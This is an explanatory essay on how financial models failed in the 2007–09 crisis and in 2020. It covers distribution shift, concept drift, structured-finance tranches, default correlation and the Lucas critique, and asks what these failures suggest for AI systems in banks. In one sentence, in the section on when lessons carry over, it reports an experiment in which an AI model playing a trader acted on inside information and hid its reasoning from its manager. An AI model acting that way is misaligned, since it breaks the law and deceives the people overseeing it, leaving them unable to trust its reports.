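# What financial model failures in crises suggest about AI systems facing unprecedented conditions

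## What financial models do and how they compare with AI systems

A financial model is a rule, usually a statistical one, for estimating something that a bank, fund or government cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a card payment is genuine, or how many people will be out of work next year. Analysts build the rule from past records, so its estimates depend on new cases resembling old ones. In 2007–09 and again in 2020, new cases suddenly became less like old ones, and many models went wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are also fitted to past data, on a far larger scale, and most large European banks now use them or similar systems. This raises the question of whether the older failures are a guide to how AI systems will behave under conditions nobody has recorded.

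Four mechanisms recur in accounts of the two crises. Models produced confident estimates about conditions missing from their data. The link between the data and the outcome changed. Many institutions failed together because they relied on similar models or held similar investments. People also overrode the models, with mixed results.

### Credit, fraud and forecasting models

A credit model takes in facts about a borrower (income, debts, missed payments, the size of the loan) and puts out a probability of default, meaning failure to repay as agreed, typically within the next year. The classic version is logistic regression. It multiplies each input x by a weight b, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

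p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

To fit the model, the lender collects old loans with known outcomes, and a computer searches for the weights that make those repayments and defaults most probable. A decision tree estimates the same risk by sorting borrowers through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their debts exceed 40% of income. It then gives each final group the default rate of the past borrowers in that group.

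Tree-based models are now the more common choice, at least in one small sample. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held with 13 of them. Those banks mainly used tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. According to the paper, it is not yet settled whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act, so the legal line between financial models and AI is unclear.

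A fraud model scores each payment using inputs such as the amount, the merchant, the time, the device, and how these compare with the account's recent habits. It produces the score within a fraction of a second, and if the score is above some threshold, the bank blocks the payment or alerts an investigator. The bank fits the model to past payments that it has labelled fraudulent or genuine. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the fuller summary of the same meetings, gives gradient boosting as a typical technique. Gradient boosting adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

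An economic forecasting model uses past figures for output, prices, employment and interest rates to project those figures over the next few years, often with a range of uncertainty. Economists fit the model's equations to how the figures have moved together in the past. They have very little data to do this with, since forty years of quarterly data give only 160 observations of each figure, while a large card issuer has records of millions of payments. Forecasts also serve as inputs to other models. A bank estimating next year's loan losses may put an unemployment forecast into its credit model, and any error in the forecast will then affect the loss estimate.

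Some errors take longer to discover than others. Customers tend to complain about a strange payment within days or weeks, but it can take a year to discover that a loan is bad.

### A lender's model when unemployment doubles

Suppose a lender has 10,000 loans, and fitted its default model to ten years in which unemployment stayed between 4% and 6%. To keep things simple, the model has one input: whether the borrower missed a payment in the past year. Of borrowers with a clean record, 1% default; of the rest, 11% do. With 9,000 borrowers in the clean group and 1,000 in the other, the model's figure is 200 defaults, and about 200 happen. This model has good calibration, which means that its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. (Calibration alone is a modest virtue. A model that gave all 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default would have it too, and would be useless for choosing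 between them.)

Then unemployment goes from 5% to 10%. Two quite different things can happen to the model, and the invented numbers below keep them apart.

| | Clean record | Missed a payment | Defaults the model predicts | Defaults that happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 9,000 borrowers, 1% default | 1,000 borrowers, 11% default | 200 | 200 |
| Input shift only | 7,000 borrowers, 1% default | 3,000 borrowers, 11% default | 400 | 400 |
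| Relationship shift only | 9,000 borrowers, 3% default | 1,000 borrowers, 23% default | 200 | 500 |

In an input shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of the outcome given those inputs, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, more people may have missed payments, but they are no riskier than people with missed payments were before. Losses could double and the model's risk estimates would still be correct. In a relationship shift, often called concept drift, P(y|x) changes. For example, the risk for someone with a clean record might rise from 1% to 3%, perhaps because anyone who loses a job now takes a year to find another.

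A real doubling of unemployment would presumably bring both shifts. The relationship shift is harder to detect because the inputs stay the same, as in the bottom row of the table. A lender that monitors only its borrowers' records will not notice it until the defaults come in. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops allowed a model to keep learning after deployment, so a model would keep using the old relationship until someone refitted it.

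Forecasters of the whole economy face the same problem. In her speech *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty*, ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) argued that recent shocks "are themselves transforming the structure". One of her examples was the pandemic, which set off a lasting shift towards bringing production back home. An equation fitted to earlier trade patterns would then describe an economy that no longer fully existed.

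The table does not show a further difficulty, which is that 10% unemployment is out of distribution for this lender, meaning it lies outside the range or pattern of the data behind the model. Suppose the lender had been more careful and included the unemployment rate as an input. For a typical borrower, let the fitted risk be 2% when unemployment is 5%, and let each extra point of unemployment add 0.2 to z in the formula above. The logistic model gives 2.4% at 6% unemployment and, by extending the same curve, 5.3% at 10%. A decision tree fitted to the same loans puts all higher unemployment rates in its last group, so it gives roughly 2.4% at 10% unemployment and would give the same at 30%. The two models agree almost perfectly on everything in the lender's records, but at 10% unemployment the logistic model's estimate is more than double the tree's. The lender cannot tell from its records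 which estimate is closer to the true risk, and neither output comes with a warning that it is for conditions outside the data.

An input can be out of distribution even if none of its individual values is extreme. For example, the combination of a high salary last year, a spotless record and no work this month may put a borrower out of distribution.

The lender's staff can override a model by replacing or changing its output or decision, as when a loan officer refuses an applicant whom the model would pass. An overlay is an override applied to a whole portfolio. If each loan is €10,000 and the lender loses 60% of the balance on a default, the 200 defaults predicted by the model require reserves of €1.2 million. Managers who expect 500 defaults would add an overlay of €1.8 million. The scope for overrides varies. In the ECB workshops, credit models mostly supported a human decision, but banks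 sometimes automated small retail loans, and at some of them the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked.

### The three episodes

In the early and mid-2000s, US lenders offered "subprime" mortgages to people with poor credit histories or small down payments, and repackaged the loans into securities for investors. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath* dates the peak of house prices to the beginning of 2007. After that, the value of the securities depended on how far prices might fall. The FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, says the problems at first seemed limited to certain states and to subprime loans. They then spread to the national housing market and became the most severe financial crisis since the Great Depression.

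The second episode occurred during the first but involved different models and lasted days. Some hedge funds use models to rank shares, then buy those that rank well and bet against those that rank badly. They often use leverage, or borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses. In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of these funds had unprecedented losses. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) hypothesized that one or more large portfolios had to sell quickly, and that the sales put pressure on other funds. In a 2008 sequel with the same main title, they traced the start of the selling to July.

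The 2020 pandemic came from outside finance. Governments closed workplaces and then supported the incomes of many of the people affected, a combination with no close precedent in banks' data. The Bank of England surveyed banks that year on how their machine learning was performing. *When models fail*, a chapter in a book on model risk, contrasts the failures of 2007–08 ("we should have seen it coming") with those of 2020 ("we could not have seen this coming"). That seems a fair way to apportion blame, but it matters less for explaining how the models failed, since a model whose data lack the relevant conditions has the same gap whether or not its builders could have known better.

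### General-purpose AI and its use in banks

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task without being built separately for each, whereas developers train narrow AI for one specific task. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. Credit and fraud models are narrow. The main example of general-purpose AI is the large language model. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of weights to make the text that actually followed more probable. In principle, the lender did the same with its old loans. Further training favours answers that people rate highly or that a program can check. The finished system produces text, computer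 code or instructions to other software, and, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out, it can answer the same query differently on different occasions.

Banks have quickly adopted generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). Lagarde gave recent figures in a Frankfurt speech on 1 October 2026, which the ECB published as *Where AI risks meet* (2026). *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), in The Brussels Times, reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks now use generative AI. In spring 2023, very few of the 85 EU banks in a survey that Cecchetti and colleagues reproduce reported using language-processing software. The samples differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but use has almost certainly risen.

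In *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026), Pedro Machado of the ECB's Supervisory Board listed banks' uses of generative AI, including IT operations, legal and document work, and front-line uses such as customer support. None of the 13 banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops used it to score credit or detect fraud; for credit scoring, they cited development time, cost and trustworthiness. The sample is small, and the answers are self-reported and more than a year old. But the ECB chose banks that already reported using AI for these purposes, so if anything the sample leans towards keen adopters. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) made up 17% of all AI uses in UK finance. A typical large bank therefore probably uses narrow models to score loans and payments,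 and language models to draft, search and write code.

AI agents, which act towards a goal with limited human direction, may change this. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) counted publicly announced AI uses at 50 banks and classed 31% of new ones in the first quarter of 2026 as agentic, up from 15% a quarter earlier. Announcements only roughly indicate what banks are actually using. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she thought that could change quickly. Lagarde cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

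### When a lesson carries over

Resemblances between a mortgage model and a chatbot are easy to find but prove little. A lesson from finance applies to AI systems only if the same mechanism operates in them and the conditions that made it harmful are also present.

If ten banks use the same language model to summarise contracts and it misreads the same clause for all of them, many institutions are wrong at once, as in August 2007. But on Khandani and Lo's account, the harm that August spread through prices, because one fund's sales cut the value of what the others held. Misreading the contracts would not have this effect. If the model had authority to trade with borrowed money at all ten banks, the conditions for that harm might well return, which is why the 5% figure matters more here than the nine in ten.

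Measurement is needed to establish whether the mechanism operates at all. Cecchetti and colleagues list eleven features of AI that could worsen financial risk, in order of importance. Similarity between models comes third. Reliance on past data, which they expect to make AI struggle with tail events (outcomes with few or no examples in the data), comes ninth. They call the list speculative, and it reflects informed judgement about what ought to happen. Unlike a scorecard with fixed inputs, a language model can at least take in a description of new conditions when it is used. Measurements also become outdated as AI improves. Breeden noted that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four in 2024. A weakness that researchers found in a model two years ago may therefore have disappeared or now appear elsewhere.

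A lesson that fails the test is not evidence that AI systems are safe, because they can fail in ways that no credit model could. Lagarde cited an experiment in which an AI model played a trader in a simulation. The model acted on inside information and then concealed its reasoning from its manager.

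## How credit models gave confident answers about conditions missing from their data

The subprime mortgages of 2005 and 2006 show unusually clearly how credit models performed outside their data, because many of the forecasts survive. Hardly any subprime loans existed before 1998, and national house prices then rose until 2006, so analysts had almost no examples of how subprime borrowers behaved when prices fell. They made forecasts anyway, some of which were very good.

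### Two ways to be wrong about falling prices

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, split the growth in foreclosures into two parts. With f for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time,

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

The sensitivity df/dp measures how many more foreclosures follow from a given fall in prices, while dp/dt describes how prices change over time. An analyst can get one badly wrong and the other right. The two aren't fully separate, since foreclosures also push prices down, but the distinction is good enough for sorting forecasts. It also applies to an AI system facing new conditions, which might give a sound answer about what would follow from an unprecedented event and still treat the event as nearly impossible.

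To find out which mistake people had made, Gerardi and colleagues read rating agency publications and reports that analysts at five large banks wrote between 2004 and 2006. They anonymized the banks as Bank A to Bank E.

Standard & Poor's (S&P), which grades debt from AAA, the safest, downwards, made the worst error about sensitivity. In September 2005, it worked through a scenario in which house prices fell over two years by 30% for half of a pool of mortgages and by 10% for the other half. This was very close to what later happened. But S&P put total losses at only 5.82% of the amount lent, and concluded that no investment-grade bond (BBB− or better) would default or be downgraded. Its forecast of about 3.4% for the first three years was about right, but it missed the heavy losses that came afterwards. Analysts at Bank A ran the same scenario through their own model and published a loss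 estimate more than twice S&P's.

Six months earlier, in June 2005, Bank A's analysts had declined to project losses for price growth below 2.5% because their data contained "no meaningful home price declines". This was sensible and apparently rare. The analysts had to make that decision themselves, because the model, like the lender's curve at 10% unemployment, would have returned a number anyway.

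Bank B did project losses for a fall in house prices. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, identify the bank as Lehman Brothers and print the loss forecast for each of its five scenarios from August 2005. For comparison, the last column below gives the meltdown scenario a 25% chance and keeps the relative odds of the other four.

| Scenario | House prices | Lehman's probability | Forecast loss | Probability with a likelier meltdown |
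| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% | 11.8% |
| (No name) | Up 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% | 11.8% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% | 39.5% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% | 25% |

Prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. By late summer 2008, the implied lifetime losses on a benchmark set of 2005 deals were between 17% and 22%. The forecast of 17.1% was very good for conditions missing from the data, though perhaps a little lucky.

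The trouble was the 5%. Weighting each loss by Lehman's probabilities gives

0.15 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 3.2 + 0.50 × 5.6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1 = 6.0%

If the probability of a meltdown is 25%, the average loss is 8.3%, and if it is 50%, the average loss is 11.3%. Raising the probability fivefold, from 5% to 25%, adds only 2.3 points to the average loss. But it makes an investor who holds only the safest claims on the pool, and loses money only in a meltdown, five times as likely to lose. This is one reason an average is a poor summary of this kind of risk.

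### Forecasting a crash without one in the data

One way to estimate how sensitive missed mortgage payments were to house prices was to compare places. Analysts at JPMorgan noted in April 2006 that 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen only 6% since the loans began. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 87%, 2% were behind. Gerardi and colleagues extended the analysts' fitted relationship to a 20% fall in prices, which gives 35% of borrowers behind and losses of 4% by May 2008. The actual figures for a benchmark set of deals were 37% and 3.37%.

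They also tested what a modeller could have forecast in early 2005. They fitted standard default models to data ending in 2004, supplied the house prices that came later, and checked the forecasts. In one test, they used Massachusetts property records to fit a model to homes bought between 2000 and 2004, when prices in the state rose by more than 10% a year. The model accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among subprime borrowers who bought in 2004, and 63% among those who bought in 2005.

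The data used to fit this model included almost no owners who owed more than their homes were worth. The model still extrapolated fairly well because of the shape of its formula. In a proportional hazards model, the chance of foreclosure in each quarter is a baseline multiplied by a factor for each of the owner's circumstances, so the risk rises along a curve as the owner's stake in the home shrinks. The curve kept roughly the right shape when that stake fell below zero. Gerardi and colleagues point out that a linear model could not have done this. Like the lender's records, the data gave no basis for choosing between the two formulas, and the usual one happened to work.

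More surprisingly, adding a crash to the data made the forecasts worse. Massachusetts house prices fell by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992, and a model fitted to 1990–2004 had many owners from that slump to learn from. It accounted for little more than half of the foreclosures among the 2004 buyers and a third among those from 2005. The older records held few people who had bought with a subprime loan, and the model put such a buyer at 3.4 times the foreclosure risk of an ordinary one, against 5.5 times in the 2000–2004 data and more than 7 times once the crisis itself was included. A housing slump among conventional borrowers was the wrong slump. (Lenders had also changed whom they lent to and on what terms.)

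A cautious reader in 2005 might reasonably have hesitated to rely too heavily on these successes. Even the better model missed over a third of the foreclosures among the 2005 buyers. Gerardi and colleagues concede that the results depended on the choice of specification, so a firm that wanted a comforting answer could have picked a model that gave one.

### How pooling magnifies a small error

Banks pooled thousands of subprime mortgages and issued securities, called tranches, that were ranked claims on the pool. Losses reach the lowest-ranked tranche first, and a higher one loses money only after those below it have lost all their value. This can make a safe bond out of risky loans, but a small error in estimating the loans' risk can make the bond much less safe than it appears.

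Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* gives an example, adapted from a book by Robert Pozen. Take 100 loans that each pay $1 or nothing. Each has a 5% chance of default, and the defaults are independent. The tenth tranche pays $1 if nine or fewer loans default, so its chance of failing is the chance of ten or more defaults:

P(fail) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k), summed from k = 10 to 100

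Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k loans default. The sum comes to 2.8%. Suppose a second-level pool combines the tenth tranche from each of 100 such pools and is sliced in the same way. Its tenth tranche has a 0.05% probability of failing, or about 1 in 1,800, so it looks extremely safe even though the underlying loans are no better.

Suppose the true default rate is 6%. The original tenth tranche then fails 7.8% of the time, and the second-level one about 25% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the loans' estimated default rate means that the second-level tranche, which looked safest, is more than 400 times as likely to fail as estimated.

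A small rise in the default rate has a large effect because the cut-off stays at ten while the expected number of failures rises towards it. At a 5% default rate, the expected number of defaults is five and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so ten defaults is 2.3 standard deviations above the average. At 6%, the gap shrinks to 1.7 standard deviations. In the second-level pool, the same rise increases the expected number of failed tranches from 2.8 to 7.8, which removes most of the safety margin.

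If loans were independent, this might be tolerable, because a lender could measure the default rate well enough. Records of 10,000 independent loans with a true default rate of 5% will usually give an estimate within about 0.4 of a percentage point. But the same economy affects all the loans, so records of 10,000 loans from one good year are closer to a single observation than to 10,000 independent ones.

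### Defaults that arrive together

The standard way to model this gives every borrower a score, X, with a shared part and a private part:

X = √R × M + √(1 − R) × e

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. R is a correlation between 0 and 1, and it sets how much the economy matters compared with luck. A borrower defaults if X falls below a threshold, chosen so that the long-run default rate is PD. For a given state of the economy, the share of borrowers who default is then

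N[(G(PD) − √R × M) / √(1 − R)]

where N converts a score into the probability of falling below it, and G does the reverse. This is the one-factor Gaussian model. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) credits its foundations to Merton and Vasicek. The Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, built the formula into its rules, and its current chapter on the subject, the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, still uses N, G and a correlation.

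Take PD = 5% and R = 0.2. In a typical year M is 0, and 3.3% of borrowers default. For the bad state, the Basel rules take the worst year in a thousand, which is M = −3.09. Since G(0.05) is −1.645,

N[(−1.645 + 0.447 × 3.09) / 0.894] = N[−0.29] = 38%

With R at zero, the answer would have been 5% in every state of the economy.

The same correlation can go into the tranche example, with one economy behind all 100 pools.

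| Assumption about the loans | Tenth tranche fails | Tenth tranche of the second-level pool fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% default rate, independent | 2.8% | 0.05% |
| 6% default rate, independent | 7.8% | About 25% |
| 5% default rate, correlation of 0.2 | About 16% | About 27% |

In the bottom row, the estimate for each loan is exactly right, but the second-level security, which was supposed to be about fifty times safer than the tranches inside it, is more likely to fail than they are. In a mildly bad year, when 6% or 7% of loans default, roughly a tenth of the tranches fail, and ten failures are enough to make the second-level security fail.

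In *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), Coval, Jurek and Stafford ran a more realistic simulation of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are tranches cut from a pool of debts. They modelled 40 pools of 100 bonds, gave each bond a 5% chance of default over five years, and assumed that investors would recover half the value of a defaulted bond. They set the correlation at 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools, which is a generous assumption. The tranche that absorbed losses between 6% and 12% of a pool was rated BBB−. When they pooled 40 of these tranches and sliced again, the equivalent tranche was rated AAA.

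Raising the bonds' default probability to 7.5% lowered that AAA security's rating to the BBB range. At 10%, the security lost half its expected payoff and fell off the rating scale. Doubling the correlation without changing the default probability lowered its rating to B, well below investment grade. The top tranche of an ordinary, single-level pool lost only 0.01% of its expected payoff when the default probability doubled.

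Coval and colleagues conclude that the agencies could have given most of these securities high ratings only if they were "extraordinarily confident" about default risks and correlations. They would have needed that confidence because the investment grades differ so little in default risk. In Fitch's historical figures for corporate bonds, annual default rates across all ten investment grades run only from 0.02% to 0.75%, so an error of a few hundredths of a percentage point can put a bond in the wrong grade. By Fitch's count, about 60% of structured products worldwide were nevertheless rated AAA, against less than 1% of corporate issues. Of 30 CDO tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 were downgraded from AAA to junk. Model error was probably not the only cause, since rating analysts sometimes adjusted the models' results upwards.

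### What 999 normal days can show

Modelers need data to estimate both the correlation between defaults and the losses in the worst year in a thousand. Daníelsson (2008) objected in *Blame the Models* that nobody can estimate annual losses at this level without data on such events. Nor can anyone backtest the estimate by comparing the model's past predictions with what then happened. Many ratings relied on samples that did not include even one recession. In a boom, people default because of personal misfortunes, so defaults look nearly independent, and a model fitted to boom data will have a low correlation.

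He also tried the much easier task of estimating the loss on $1,000 of IBM shares that should be exceeded on only one day in a hundred. Five common methods and three lengths of data gave answers from $17.70 to $32.60, and there was no satisfactory way to choose between them. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2017) found in *Model risk of risk models* that risk models largely agree in calm periods and diverge when markets are in distress. Agreement between models in calm periods is therefore weak evidence that any of them will be right later.

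A normal distribution fitted to data also gives a precise probability for events far outside that data. In August 2007, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such day would not be expected in many lifetimes of the universe, which strongly suggests that the distribution was wrong.

Sometimes adding one month of data is enough to expose the problem. *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability* (2020), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, uses the example of the 109 fatal terrorist attacks in the United States over the 31 years to August 2001. The 95th percentile of that record is three deaths. Including September 2001 raises it to 13, still far below the number who died on the 11th.

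Danielsson argues in *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem* that a longer data record often would not help models deal with financial crises. A typical developed country has a systemic crisis about once in 43 years and the acute phase is short, so perhaps 999 days in a thousand are normal. On those days, banks try to maximise profit. On the remaining day they try to survive, so they stop lending, hoard cash and sell what they can, even at a heavy loss. Often, different people make the decisions too. Data from a million more normal days would therefore only describe normal behaviour more precisely. Traders also change how they protect themselves after a crisis, so the next calm period is not quite like the last.

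Switzerland pegged the franc to the euro from 2011 until January 2015. The economist John Kay notes that some banks' risk models estimated the franc's volatility from its past daily movements. Those movements were small because of the peg, so the data contained no information about how the franc would behave without it.

VoxEU's *When risk models hallucinate* uses "hallucination", a term more familiar from chatbots, for what happens when people force a model to estimate the likelihood of extreme events it has never been trained on.

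The figure of 999 is a round one, and the argument applies to some forecasts more than others. Lehman's and JPMorgan's forecasts show that data from good years can reveal a good deal about how households respond once prices fall, but the data were far less useful for estimating the chance of a fall. In December 2005, Bank A's analysts called the risk of a national decline "remote" and observed that annual house price growth had not been negative since at least 1992. Thirteen years without a fall is very little evidence that the risk is remote. Even if each year were independent, an annual risk of about 20% would produce such a run one time in twenty.

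### Whether beliefs or models caused the losses

Foote and colleagues take the good conditional forecasts as evidence that faulty mortgage models were not the main problem. In their account, borrowers, lenders and investors shared an over-optimistic belief about house prices. Lending to people with poor credit and no proof of income made sense under that belief, because the house would cover the debt if prices kept rising.

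The people who knew the mortgage business best lost the most: Citigroup's losses had reached $42.9 billion by June 2008, and executives at Bear Stearns had put their own money into its failing mortgage funds. The biggest winner, the hedge fund manager John Paulson, had never traded mortgages. He relied on a simple chart that anyone could have drawn. It showed that house prices had risen 1.4% a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and over 7% a year in the next five years. To return to their trend, they would have to fall by almost 40%. JPMorgan's analysts titled their September 2007 house price update "Near bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation), and their November update began "UGLY!"

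On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan wondered how experts could correctly predict what would happen to the bonds given house prices, yet fail at what he considered the easier task of predicting whether prices would keep rising. A reader replied that predicting house prices was the harder task, just as predicting a share's dividends for the next ten years is harder than calculating the profit once you know them. This seems right, and it helps explain the pattern in Lehman's table. Another reader noticed that Lehman's probabilities were all round numbers and suspected that nobody had taken them very seriously.

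Foote and colleagues' account fits the mortgage bonds much better than the CDOs, as their own figures show. Among AAA mortgage bonds issued in 2006 without a government-backed guarantee, fewer than 10% lost investors any money, because the lower tranches absorbed the losses as designed. Among AAA tranches of CDOs built from those lower tranches, about 90% did. The mortgage analysts had modelled how a fall in house prices would affect individual loans. The CDO analysts instead took correlations from past market prices, including the price of insurance against default on BBB bonds, found them low, and assumed they would stay low. Their data included no nationwide fall in house prices, so their model did not account for one.

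Optimism about house prices cannot excuse the AAA ratings given to CDOs made of BBB tranches. Lehman gave a 5% chance to a "meltdown" scenario in which losses would have been massive on all but the highest-rated mortgage bonds, which would have ruined these CDOs. Fitch's model for rating CDOs took the ten-year default probability of an AAA bond to be 0.19%. So even by Lehman's optimistic probabilities, the CDOs were more than twenty times too risky for their rating. The 5% was one bank's guess, and the time horizons do not match exactly, but the gap is too wide for either to matter much.

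Beliefs about house prices explain why so many people bought mortgages and mortgage bonds, but the CDOs' ratings came from a faulty model of correlation and contradicted the sellers' own research. At UBS, mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB bonds, while the bank issued and invested in CDOs made from such bonds. To explain why the analysts did not tell their co-workers, Foote and colleagues can only suggest that the people who saw the danger had no incentive to speak up, or that nobody listened.

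## How changes in behaviour and policy broke the link between data and outcome

When the link between borrowers' data and their outcomes changes, a model that predicts loan defaults can be wrong even about borrowers who look just like those in its data. This happened in US subprime lending well before house prices fell, because lenders changed how they picked borrowers. It happened again in 2020, when governments and banks changed the consequences of losing a job. The unusual data from that year then distorted later models.

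### Why lenders stopped asking questions

A bank that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to look for information that isn't on the loan application. A loan officer might learn that an applicant's employer is about to close, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, call this soft information, because nobody outside the bank can verify it. Hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value), can be recorded in a database.

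Securitisation, which turns loans into securities for investors, weakens a bank's reason to interview borrowers. Investors cannot check what a loan officer heard in an interview, so the price they pay depends only on information they can verify. A bank that expects to sell a loan therefore recovers none of the cost of the interview.

A model that predicts loan defaults can become inaccurate when a lender changes how it screens applicants, even if their records look the same. In a hypothetical example, 100 applicants have identical records, but 90 have a 5% chance of default and ten have a 50% chance, and an interview tells them apart. If a lender interviews everyone and rejects the ten, 5% of its borrowers will default, and a model fitted to those loans will correctly estimate 5% for that record. If the lender then stops interviewing and lends to all 100, 9.5% will default. The model's inputs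 haven't changed, so it still estimates 5%, about half the true rate.

The lender will conduct the interviews only if it expects to keep enough of the loans. Suppose each bad loan costs its owner $10,000 on average and each interview costs $400. Interviewing all 100 applicants costs $40,000 and avoids $100,000 of losses. But if the lender sells 60% of its loans, it would bear only $40,000 of those losses, and if it sells more than that, it saves money by skipping the interviews. Lenders in Rajan and colleagues' formal model behave in much the same way, screening carefully only while the share of loans they sell stays below a threshold. In the real subprime market, that share rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

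In the formal model, investors know that lenders have stopped screening, so they pay less for the loans. The only errors come from a statistical model fitted to the older loans.

### Testing for information that nobody recorded

Soft information is by definition missing from the data, so Rajan and colleagues looked for traces of it in interest rates. For each year from 1997 to 2006, they fitted

interest rate = a + b₁ × credit score + b₂ × loan-to-value ratio + error

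and recorded R², the share of the variation in interest rates that the two inputs account for. It was about 3% in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. In 1997, two borrowers with the same score and the same loan-to-value ratio might pay quite different rates, presumably because the lender knew something else about them. By 2006 this was much less common. The spread of rates among borrowers with similar scores also narrowed, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and 2.5% a year for higher ones. That fits the theory, since soft information should matter most for people who look weak on paper.

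Default forecasts got worse after 2000, which should not have happened if credit scores had become more informative as records on subprime borrowers built up. Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, using the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and other recorded terms. They used it to predict which loans made from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults for every year's loans, and the gap kept growing. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, while the model's average prediction was 6.1%. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003 onwards, they were also larger for loans with little or no documentation of income, where a loan officer's questions would have mattered more.

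Falling house prices cannot explain the 2004 result, because the national index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Falling prices clearly matter for the later loans, so Rajan and colleagues gave the model more data. They first refitted it for each year using all earlier loans, then added house-price growth in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

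| Loans made in | Error of the 1997–2000 model | Error after refitting on all earlier loans | Error after refitting and adding later house prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

Roughly half of the refitted model's error remains after controlling for house prices (59% for 2005 and 40% for 2006), though I would not rely on the exact share.

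A lender in 2006 could not have refitted the model on the 2005 loans, because it would not have known until 2007 which of them defaulted within two years. Real forecasts would therefore have been worse than those in the middle column. The model was also fitted to years when house prices nearly always rose, so it may have underestimated the effect of a fall. If so, house prices account for some of the remaining error.

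The placebo test is more convincing. Rajan and colleagues repeated the exercise inside the period when lenders still kept most of their loans, predicting defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000 with models fitted to the years before. The average errors were close to zero. If default models just go stale after a year or two, the errors should have appeared here too. (For fully documented loans from 2000 the error was 1.8 points, which is small but not nothing.)

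The data do not show how many loans each lender sold, so Rajan and colleagues' argument rests on securitisation and forecast errors rising together in one market. Cheaper funding might also have led lenders to take on riskier borrowers. Rajan and colleagues reply that riskier borrowers would have paid higher rates, widening the spread, but the spread narrowed. That seems a good reply. They concede that securitisation and house prices may have reinforced each other, and their tests do not separate the two effects. Gerardi and colleagues' estimates for Massachusetts are also consistent with the argument, since the extra foreclosure risk of a subprime buyer was higher in newer data than in older data.

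### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

Rajan and colleagues present their result as an example of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one set of rules may not hold when the rules change, because people adapt to the new ones. He applied this argument to government policy. For example, a central bank might notice that unemployment has been lower in years of high inflation, but if it then raises inflation on purpose, workers and firms will come to expect it and the link may disappear.

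In machine learning, performative prediction occurs when using a model changes the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Ordinary fitting finds the weights with the smallest error on old data. A lender's actual losses, however, depend on the model's error on data that appear only once it is in use, and those data vary with the weights. Refitting produces new weights, which produce new data, and the process may or may not stabilise.

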